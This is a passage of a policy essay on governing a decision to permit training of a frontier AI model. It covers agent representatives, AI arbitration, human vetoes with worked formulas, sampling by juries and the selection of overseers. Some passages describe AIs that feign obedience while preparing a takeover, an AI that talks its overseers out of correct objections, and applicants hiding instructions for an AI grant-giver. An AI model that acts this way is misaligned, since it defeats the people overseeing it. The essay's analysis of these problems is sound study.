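These models had only a short profile of each voter, so agents that interview people might do better. But interviews could introduce a different inequality. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a model may misread people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't naturally use standard English. If someone gave three vague answers about AI risk, their agent would probably fill the gaps with stereotypes.

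### Drift towards the model's own answers

An agent may also fill gaps in what it knows about its user with the underlying model's default answers. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. If millions of agents ran on the same model, they could agree because of the model rather than because their users agreed. The government would then have something close to a single AI decider.

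Debate can make this worse. Anthis and his co-authors cite a 2024 experiment by Amir Taubenfeld and others in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's usual views as they argued. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents running on DeepSeek-R1 expressed similar attitudes whatever political role they were given. "Neutral" agents running on Google's Gemma often took a side, and were sometimes more extreme than the partisan agents.

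Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, proposed a mechanism for this kind of drift. In their model, an agent's next answer depends on its current answer x, another agent's answer y, and a hidden "anchor" b that keeps pulling it back:

next answer = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x)

Here α is the strength of the other agent's influence and β is the strength of the anchor's. Suppose one agent starts at 30% support for permitting the training, the other starts at 40%, and the first agent's anchor is 80%. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.3, the first agent moves to 30 + 2 + 15 = 47%. Compromise between the two agents could not produce this result, because it would leave the first agent somewhere between 30% and 40%.

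Pokharel and Dantu tested this on medical diagnosis. The anchor clearly improved predictions for a Llama model, but the evidence was weak for a Qwen model and absent for an OpenAI model. An anchor can be useful in diagnosis because it may pull the group towards the right disease, but the same pull would be a fault in an agent representing someone who disagrees with the model.

Drift may also favour one political side. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. If that carries over to debates between agents, a conservative's agent might give way too easily. Further training on different political material could substantially change the pattern, so whoever trains the agents might be able to choose which side gives way.

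One way to check for drift would be to run the same debate with agents that know nothing about their users. If the result hardly changed, the original agents' knowledge of their users would have added little to what the model already favoured.

### Permission to speak for someone

Even an agent that predicted its user's vote perfectly would need permission to cast it. A woman may know how her husband will vote, but she can't cast his vote. Habermolt's users give general permission when they set up an agent, but the agent decides which deliberations to join, and users may not know about most of them. General permission may be enough for an online discussion, but a binding vote on the training decision would need more specific permission.

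A law could require people to approve their agent's vote before it counted. If people were as inactive as Habermolt's users, most might never reply. Counting silence as approval would mean treating the agent's prediction as the person's vote. Excluding people who didn't reply would leave the decision to those with strong opinions or plenty of time, much like the volunteers who answer an invitation to a citizens' assembly.

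People also change their minds. When 200 people who roughly matched the UK population used the Habermas Machine, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. In a study by Anthis et al., people changed their preferred budgets by 15.4 points on average after speaking for themselves and by 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. An agent that sticks to what its user said in an interview may defend a view that the user would have dropped after hearing the evidence. If the agent changes its position, it may only be drifting towards the model's usual answer. The safest solution is for the agent to show its user the argument that seemed to justify a change and ask whether to change position.

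### Agents or a lottery?

Agents could reach far more people than a panel drawn by lot. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests dividing 1,000 people into virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. That takes three rounds, and ten million people would need seven. But the final statement might be bland, and it would be hard to check that it reflected what people at the first tables had said. The organisers of a lottery panel can also use quotas to correct for some of the differences in who volunteers.

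Using AI agents could also address part of Lafont's objection that everyone outside a lottery panel must defer blindly to its members. People could choose their own agent, tell it what they wanted and dismiss it if it didn't follow their instructions. These powers would give little control to someone who never checked what the agent had done. Panel members can't claim to speak for any particular person, but they can question witnesses and explain in public why they changed their minds.

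If an agent misrepresented its user, the user could read the full record of what it wrote. The developer would be the obvious one to hold responsible if a million agents made the same mistake. But the developer might be the same company that was asking for permission to train, unless the law barred that company from supplying agents.

Anthis and his co-authors suggest that agents could examine confidential information that companies or governments can't share widely. This would be useful in the training decision, since the details of safety tests could help attackers. But users couldn't see all the reasons for their agent's vote. Panel members sworn to secrecy could read the same evidence and would at least make up their own minds.

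Agents seem better suited to informing a panel than to replacing it. They could interview a million people about how much risk those people would accept, and a panel drawn by lot could use the results to help it decide. The panel could also invite a random sample of those people to a hearing and ask whether their agents had represented their views accurately.

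## Can human overseers correct an AI-run process?

If the training decision went to an AI, or to millions of agents, the law could still let an overseer review, correct or stop the process. This could combine the advantages of both designs, with the AI doing most of the work and a person catching its mistakes, but only if the overseer recognised the bad decisions and left most of the good ones alone.

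### The AI drafts and a human signs

The American Arbitration Association, a leading provider of arbitration, already offers a process of this kind, called the AI Arbitrator. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it opened in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. In May 2026 it took claims of up to $25,000, as the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reported. It now covers commercial disputes too. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes roughly these steps:

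1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes.
3. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues. The parties comment on it for the human arbitrator, whose appointment they have already had a chance to oppose.
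4. The arbitrator edits the AI's list of key issues. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analyses.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary, signs it and issues it.

The parties are well placed to correct the summaries, because they know the facts and each has a reason to object to a mistake that hurts its case. But they never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the AI gets the facts right but reasons badly from them, only the arbitrator can stop the error.

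The arbitrator may share some of the AI's blind spots. The AI's developers trained it on more than 1,500 of the association's past construction awards, or about 1,400 according to two arbitration lawyers in Law360 (2025). Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that if past awards consistently favoured certain contract clauses or industry practices, the AI may do the same. An arbitrator from the same profession might see nothing odd in a draft that did so.

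Not much is known about how the process works in practice. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association hasn't published a later count, or data on how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts, how much they change or how long they spend on them. It advertises savings of 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost, but these don't measure the quality of the awards. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, its first such figures came from early testing.

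Oversight also depends on the software around the AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 list a repaired fault that had let arbitrators move on to the sums of money before giving the required feedback on the key issues. Another had sometimes made the AI assistant give arbitrators the same answer about different documents. A third fault, still unrepaired at the time, could make a case page wrongly state that the claimant had filed no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on that page without checking the original files might miss the error.

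The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning to give one side a private, non-binding prediction of the result. This may help people settle, but it could also let them revise their arguments until the simulator predicts a win. A company that wanted permission to train a model could do the same if it had access to the AI that would judge its request, and the overseer would then see only the version that worked.

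### *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*

A case in Quebec shows what can happen when an arbitrator uses AI without such steps. A care provider, Centre de Santé Osman, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. The authority replied that the provider had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of a disagreement. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, agreed with the authority and dismissed the claim.

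Most of the authorities in the arbitrator's analysis did not exist. Gowling WLG, a law firm, counts five nonexistent sources (three court decisions, an academic article and an arbitral award) and a sixth that was real but didn't support his point. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* reports that every citation was invented. In April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026 QCCS 1360. The parties had 60 days to appoint a new arbitrator.

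The court annulled the award because Jeanniot had improperly delegated his authority to decide. Legal error isn't a reason to annul an arbitrator's award under Quebec law, and the court thought the 90-day deadline was valid anyway. As Gowling WLG explains, the court reasoned that parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and experience, so they are entitled to that person's decision and reasons. It also relied on the secrecy of deliberations, which is meant to ensure that an award reflects the arbitrator's own opinion. An award could therefore be annulled even if its result was right, because the chosen arbitrator hadn't made the decision.

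The court allowed arbitrators to use researchers, clerks, translators and reliable AI tools, and to try out their ideas on colleagues. They may not let someone or something else take over the reasoning and writing. Even if they do, a court can let the award stand if the AI's part was minor or could not reasonably have affected the outcome.

That exception is a little hard to reconcile with the result, since an arbitrator who had checked every citation might also have upheld the deadline. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* argues that the losing side could reasonably believe that Jeanniot would have decided differently if he had checked. The court also worried that invented authorities would damage public confidence in arbitration, whatever the right answer was.

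Jeanniot gave a different account. He told the magazine Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself, and only then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he didn't verify. If that is true, the AI supplied reasons for a decision he had already made. The court inferred from the false citations that he had delegated more than that, without requiring expert evidence.

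Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when there are no obvious fabrications. Better AI would make awards more accurate, but as the tools get better at citing real cases, an arbitrator who signs a plausible draft without reading it will leave less evidence of improper delegation.

The AI Arbitrator might not stay within the limit the court set. Its AI drafts both the analysis and the award, which is more than Jeanniot admits to having delegated. But the parties have agreed to the process, so they can't complain that they expected the arbitrator to write everything alone. They may still expect the arbitrator to have independent reasons for signing. As of May 2026, no court had ruled on whether this kind of AI-assisted award is enforceable, according to the National Law Review.

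Other jurisdictions may set different limits on AI's role. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. The Daily Journal thought the bill would make the AI Arbitrator almost unusable in California. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, so a court might annul an award if the AI had in effect decided the case.

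The millions of people at risk in the training decision would not have opted in to anything, so the overseer's signature would need to mean more than it does between two builders who chose the quick procedure.

### Would a veto make a better AI worse?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a human veto would worsen the decisions of an AI that decides better than humans do. This is plausible because a world chess champion would probably play worse if an amateur could veto their moves. The amateur would block brilliant moves that looked like mistakes. Something similar happened in Flint, where people overrode a tool that found defective pipes better than they did.

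Experiments also give the claim some support. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was the better judge and improve it when the human was.

But accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, and a wrongful permission to train could do far more harm than a wrongful refusal. Suppose the AI has approved an application and the overseer can only accept or block the approval. Let

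- e be the share of the AI's approvals that are wrong
- d be the share of wrong approvals that the overseer blocks
- f be the share of right approvals that the overseer blocks
- L be the cost of a wrong approval that goes ahead
- C be the cost of blocking a right one.

On average, the veto prevents e × d × L of harm per approval and causes (1 − e) × f × C. It is worth having when

e·d·L > (1 − e)·f·C.

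Suppose 5% of approvals are wrong, and the overseer blocks 60% of those and 10% of the right ones. If L is the harm from a wrong approval and C is the harm from blocking a right one, the veto prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × L = 0.03L of harm per approval and causes 0.95 × 0.1 × C = 0.095C. The veto prevents more harm than it causes if L is more than about 3.2 times C.

With these numbers, the overseer blocks 30 wrong approvals and 95 right ones out of every 1,000, so only 24% of the vetoes are correct. The share of correct outcomes falls from 95% to 88.5%, and Bentham's Bulldog would be right that the veto had made the decisions less accurate. But the veto would also reduce the number of dangerous approvals that go ahead from 50 to 20, and a government could reasonably accept 95 needless refusals in exchange.

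The multiple depends on the AI and the overseer:

| Situation | e | d | f | Veto helps if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 60% | 10% | 3.2 × C |
| Same overseer, better AI | 1% | 60% | 10% | 16.5 × C |
| Overseer who blocks more readily | 5% | 80% | 30% | 7.1 × C |
| Overseer who tosses a coin | 5% | 50% | 50% | 19 × C |

The second row shows where the chess comparison holds. As an AI improves, its overseer has fewer mistakes to catch and more good decisions to wrongly overrule. An overseer who improves one model's decisions can therefore make its successor's decisions worse.

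The coin-tosser knows nothing about the applications and helps only by refusing half of them. If 5% of approvals are wrong, and a wrong approval does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless refusal, refusing every application would be better than letting the AI decide alone. The original overseer does better than a blanket refusal until a wrong approval does about 43 times as much harm. Above that, the government would need a better AI or a better overseer before it approved anything.

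The chess comparison is also misleading because a player whose move is blocked has to make a different one, while blocking a permission leaves things as they were. The overseer could also delay the training for a month of extra tests instead of refusing it, which would make C much smaller. If even a month's delay did very little harm compared with a disaster, the sensible rule would be to test every model for an extra month, whatever the overseer thought.

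The calculation also assumes that all wrong approvals are equally harmful. An overseer who catches many small errors but misses the one that lets a model escape would have a good d and still be of little use. Finally, the calculation assumes that everyone agrees on which approvals are wrong. The AI and the overseer may agree about the danger but disagree about how much of it the public should accept, and the AI isn't far more skilled than the overseer at judging that.

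An overseer who can only block the AI's decisions can do less damage than one who can rewrite them. A company that bribed an overseer who can only block could at most ensure that an approval from the AI went through. If it bribed one who could revise drafts, as an arbitrator can, it could turn a refusal into permission.

### How often do people catch an AI's mistakes?

Governments relied on human oversight before they had much evidence that it worked. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies give governments an excuse to use flawed tools. The official who signs off also tends to take the blame for a system someone else chose. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed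 oversight works, and to submit it to democratic review, before they adopted an algorithm.

His evidence came from older systems that mostly produced scores. Today's models also produce fluent explanations, which could make their mistakes easier to spot or more convincing. Two more recent experiments suggest that people often believe these mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other half. Their medical knowledge and AI training did not fully protect them from being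 misled. The study was small and used written cases, so it can't show how the doctors would have treated real patients.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In their first experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the researchers had set it to answer correctly and lowered it by 15 points when they had set it to answer wrongly. People who consulted the chatbot followed about 93% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. They rejected more of the bad advice when they were paid for correct answers and told immediately whether they were right, but they still followed some of it.

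Those figures give a rough idea of d and f for an overseer who defers too easily. If d is 20%, f is 7% and 5% of the AI's approvals are wrong, the veto helps only when L is more than about 6.7 times C. Of every 1,000 approvals, 50 would be dangerous, and the overseer would let 40 of those through. Real overseers might do better, because they would have more time, more expertise and an explicit duty to look for mistakes. They might also do worse, because safety evidence for an advanced model is much harder to check than a short puzzle.

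People can also defer too little. In the chess teams that Danaher described, strong players sometimes weakened the team by second-guessing the computer. Telling overseers to be more sceptical could therefore raise f as much as d. Replacing the original overseer in the table with the one who blocks more readily would be worthwhile only if L were more than 19 times C, because the extra vetoes are no better than random.

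Experience with AI may change how carefully people check it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey with Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who used AI regularly trusted it much more than those who didn't. Regular users may have learned that AI deserves their trust, or people who already trusted it may use it more. The survey didn't test whether respondents could spot AI's errors. Gorer fears that arbitrators will gradually become reviewers of the AI's output instead of independent judges.

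Frontier models are getting harder to oversee, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

As a precaution, overseers could write down a provisional answer before they see the AI's, so that they would have to explain to themselves any change of mind. In the AI Arbitrator, the human arbitrator gives feedback on each key issue before the draft award appears. This may have some of the same effect, but the arbitrator still sees the AI's analysis first. Forming an independent answer first would use up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

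### The committee that stopped objecting

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has only nominal control. Its members could still say no, but they have stopped trying because the AI always wins the argument.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* describes an everyday example of this. A programmer gives a coding tool a general goal, then accepts whatever it suggests unless two seconds' glance shows the suggestion to be insane. As an overseer, that programmer has a d close to zero for any mistake that takes more than two seconds to notice. An arbitrator with many drafts to review could slip into the same habit.

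The committee's record of overruling the AI can't show whether it was right to drop its objections. It would rarely overrule a perfect AI, because there would be nothing to correct, but it would just as rarely overrule an AI persuasive enough to talk it out of every correct objection. Similarly, if the American Arbitration Association announced that arbitrators changed only 2% of drafts, that figure could mean that the drafts were excellent or that nobody read them carefully.

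The best way to tell whether overseers can catch an AI's errors is to plant some. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays and counting how many the screeners find. The organisers of the training decision could give the nine members some old applications with a known flaw, along with an AI report recommending approval. If the members missed most of the flaws, their approval of a real application would be little evidence that it was sound. The test would also need some sound applications, since members who expected a trap might reject everything.

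The committee also wrongly assumed that it had to win the argument. A much more intelligent system could probably find a convincing answer to any objection, including a correct one. The law could let overseers block a permission without refuting the AI's case for it, and send the application back for more tests. They would veto more applications needlessly, but their oversight would not depend on debating better than the system.

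A system that accepts every veto may still not be under control. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs pretend to be obedient while they prepare to take over. For several months, politicians and company heads go on arguing and giving orders, and the AIs carry them out, but the humans have already lost the power to stop the AIs. An overseer of the training decision would therefore need control over the computers as well as a vote.

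The *Types of Handoff to AIs* draft predicts the opposite danger, that people will keep a human in the process long after this has stopped helping. The second row of the table shows how that could happen. But a commenter on the draft argued that handing over decisions completely would probably go well only if the AIs were wise about very hard-to-check questions, were really trying to do what people wanted, and weren't seeking power. Somebody would have to establish all that before dismissing the overseers, and overseers are weakest on hard-to-check questions.

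### Judging a sample

In *AI as the Engine, Humans as the Steering Wheel* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a system in which many AIs compete to answer a large number of questions while a human jury answers only a few. The system gives more weight or money to the AIs whose answers best match the jury's. One use is to divide funding among thousands of open-source software projects, where a jury could carefully compare a few pairs of projects but not all of them.

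Later that year, Buterin argued against letting a single AI hand out money, because applicants would fill their applications with hidden instructions to pay them. He preferred an open market where anyone could submit a model. Anyone could also demand a spot check, which a human jury would judge.

The jurors would have time to think about each case and could answer before seeing what any AI had said, so they would be less likely to defer to the AIs. If the AIs didn't know which cases the jury would choose, they would have to do well on all of them. But the AIs would learn to predict what jurors think, including the jurors' mistakes, so an AI might do better by matching a common prejudice than by giving the right answer.

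Sampling is much better for detecting a bad system than for stopping a particular bad decision. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, 5% of them wrong, and a jury examines 60 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong decision is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But any particular wrong decision has only a 6% chance of being in the sample, and the jury might not recognise it. Such a low chance of catching an error would be acceptable for small grants, which the organisers can correct in the next round, but not for permission to train a dangerous model, which someone might steal before the jury met.

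Training decisions would also be too few to sample. A government might receive a dozen applications a year, and a panel could examine every one. But each application could contain thousands of test results, and an AI might have judged them all before recommending approval. The nine members could pick 60 of those results at random, examine the original records with independent experts, and reach their own conclusions before reading the AI's. If they disagreed with it too often, they could refuse to rely on the rest of its report. They would also have to examine the most dangerous findings in every application, because a random sample would probably miss a single test in which the model being tested had tried to escape.

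## How should the overseers be chosen, and who chooses the choosers?

Nine overseers could examine every dangerous test result and still have a weak claim to overrule the AI if the company had picked all nine of them. A president could pick them instead, but somebody had to choose the president too. This is the selection regress: someone must also have chosen whoever chooses the decision-makers. It follows from two assumptions:

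1. A person or body has the right to make binding decisions only if a selector with the right to choose it did so.
2. Choosing a decision-maker for a whole group is itself a binding decision.

Under these assumptions, every selector needs an earlier selector. The chain must therefore go back forever, loop back to a selector already in it, or stop at someone nobody chose. It can't go back forever because human history is too short. It can't loop because a parliament that gets its rights from the voters can't also be the source of the voters' rights. And under the first assumption, a selector nobody chose has no right to choose. If both assumptions were true, nobody would have the right to decide anything. Anyone who thinks some governments are legitimate must therefore accept that a selector can have the right to choose for some other reason.

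Every design for the training decision faces the regress. If a president appoints the nine, the chain runs back through the voters to the people who wrote the electoral law. An AI decider has at least two chains. One runs through the officials who pick the model and may lead back to voters. The other runs through the developer, which writes the model's specification, to its directors and shareholders. Someone must also choose the overseers, and having another AI do it would only add a link, because someone would have to choose that AI.

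### Where the chain can stop

One answer is that people consent to the rules for choosing overseers at the founding. This works well in arbitration, where both sides agree to the rules before anyone appoints an arbitrator. For a country, it assumes that the founding generation's consent binds later generations who never gave theirs. Hardly anyone alive has voted on any part of the US Constitution. Its defenders can reply that Americans can still amend it, but then its legitimacy depends mostly on the continuing power to change the rules rather than on the original consent.

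Founding consent is even weaker for a company whose decisions affect outsiders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that customers and workers can bargain with the company, but the general public has no contract with it and so no way to charge for the harm it suffers. When the founders and investors agree on who should oversee the company, they can't consent on the public's behalf.

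A lottery replaces the selector's preferences with chance, so nobody needs a mandate to pick the overseers. But someone still has to choose the pool, the quotas and the question, so a lottery depends on people accepting the organisers' choices. Those choices are at least easier to publish and check than a president's reasons for preferring one candidate.

Rivals who can veto each other's candidates each need only find the result tolerable, even if they disagree about who has the right to choose. This assumes that the rivals know the candidates equally well and together represent everyone with something at stake. Two AI companies, for example, could veto every candidate who was likely to refuse them both.

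Another answer is to have several selectors check one another. Suppose three selectors each fill three of the nine seats, permission takes six votes, and the company has a 20% chance of capturing any one selector. The company would need to capture at least two. If the selectors are independent, the chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%, about half its chance against a single selector. If half of each selector's 20% comes from a cause that affects all three at once, such as one very large donor, the chance rises to about 13%, and if all of it does, the chance is 20%.

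More capable AI could make such checks less independent. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that safeguards that work separately today would begin to fail together under a superintelligent authority, because they all depend on people's ability to understand what it is doing. Similarly, if all three selectors relied on the same AI to assess candidates, they might all make the same mistake.

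Fixed terms limit how long a badly chosen overseer can serve, and a power of removal can end the term sooner. Rost describes a theory in which authority resembles a trustee's duty. The people under it need not have chosen the trustee, but the trustee must act in their interest and the arrangement must be revocable. A child doesn't choose a guardian, but a court can replace one who behaves badly. Removal depends on someone recognising bad behaviour in time. Rost adds that a body shouldn't need abilities it lacks in order to use its override. A parliament could easily check whether a panel member owned shares in an AI company, but would struggle to check whether the member had judged a safety test correctly.

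Longer terms also reduce the number of members one president can appoint. If the members of a nine-seat panel serve for six years and a third of the seats fall vacant every two years, a president fills six seats in a four-year term. With nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, the president would fill only four.

Under each of these methods, whoever selects the overseers still needs a justification for that role. It seems best to end the chain of selectors with the people who must live with the decisions and can change the rules for making them. Nobody chose these people, but they have a claim to a say because the decisions can affect them. The other methods can then limit the power of everyone between the public and the panel.

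### Three company bodies

Some technology companies have set up bodies to check their own decisions, and in each case the chain of selectors leads back to the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. Meta's Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove content from its social networks or leave it up. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is responsible for safety oversight and is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

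| | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the first members | Anthropic's board | Meta chose the co-chairs, then chose the others jointly with them | OpenAI's board |
| Who replaces them | The trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Board members select, and the board's trustees appoint | The Foundation's board |
| What they can block | No release directly, but they elect four of seven directors | Meta's decisions on individual posts | The release of a model |
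| Who pays, or can overrule or dissolve them | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Meta pays, through a trust it can't take the money back from | The Foundation, which owns part of the company and has promised to keep the committee |

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, "in consultation with" the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of a later appointment. This system keeps investors from picking the trustees, but it depends on the first five being well chosen and recognising good successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

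Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic through the trust, but they may still want to work there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But a rule against such moves would spare outsiders from wondering whether that prospect affects the remaining trustees.

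The trust's main power is over the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's stock-market filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A Wall Street Journal article, republished in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), said the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the company's certificate of incorporation gave the trust at least a right to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

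Even the power to elect a majority of the board gives the trust control only if the trust uses it. In early October, loops counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and an empty seat that the trust had not filled since May. Until the trust filled that seat, it had no majority on the board it was supposed to control, and the chief executive could break ties.

Anthropic's founders, a board committee and employees can also check the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. If the board's nominating committee objects to the trust's choice for one designated seat, the committee can put that choice to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee,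 according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?* Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

That partly supports an older criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had said from the start that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, because the design was an experiment and might need repairs. That power limits the trust even if its design is sound.

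Meta's Oversight Board has a narrower job and more formal independence. Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* links to a trust agreement meant to protect the board's judgement from Meta. Under the charter, the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law, but it can reject the board's wider policy recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the board made between 2020 and 2025. That is a respectable share, but we can't tell from it whether Meta accepted the recommendations it had most reason to resist.

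Meta gave the Oversight Board's trust $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. The board says that these contributions are irrevocable and that the trust can spend them only on the board's work. A ruling Meta dislikes can't cost the board money it already has, but Meta can decline to give more. Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the latest contribution lasts through 2028. A board that wanted to continue after that would have a reason to stay on good terms with Meta.

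OpenAI's safety committee has the strongest formal power over AI models. The board created it in 2024, with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. Fortune (2024) reported that an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, replaced it a few months later, with authority to delay launches. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirmed that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. The directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits, when they make safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, called this the most important of the 20 concessions officials obtained.

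The committee is close to the company it oversees. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would not sit on the company's board but that the other three members did. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so a decision that hurts OpenAI's profits also makes the Foundation poorer. One critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee about a month before that deadline, has no vote on the company's board.

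Christiano's career shows how few people seem qualified for these jobs. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, was one of Anthropic's first five trustees, and advises the US government centre that tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all matters at the centre involving OpenAI and from all its model evaluations. Recusal deals with the conflict of interest but takes an expert away from the work he knows best. If several oversight bodies draw on the same few experts, they may be less independent than they look.

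Overseers with formal powers also need people willing to back their decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its undisputed right to fire Altman. He was back within four days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the firing. Still, the outcome might make future directors more reluctant to block a valuable model.

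None of the three bodies has a publicly documented veto over training. A power to stop a release would come too late to affect the decision to train, because the model would already exist. Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay himself. Voters chose none of these overseers. The closest thing to a public check is at OpenAI, where the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the conditions.

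### Who chooses the evaluators?

An oversight body can act only on what it knows, so much depends on the people who test the models. The law that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading companies. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz had reported in October that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but wanted the other measures to apply to the whole industry. Embedded evaluators can see more than outsiders can, but they depend on the company for access, and a company that invited them voluntarily can ask them to leave.

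A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because it would not require evaluators to be licensed. Without that requirement, a company could hire a friendly or incompetent firm and still say that outsiders had tested its model. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part of the bill, one that would have overridden some state laws.

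Licensing would remove the worst evaluators, but companies could still choose the most lenient of the rest, much as brokerage firms did with arbitrators. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for this problem in pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluations are harder to recheck than smokestack readings, but it is no safer to let AI companies pick their own examiners.

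A dispute at OpenAI shows that evaluators also depend on the company's staff. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

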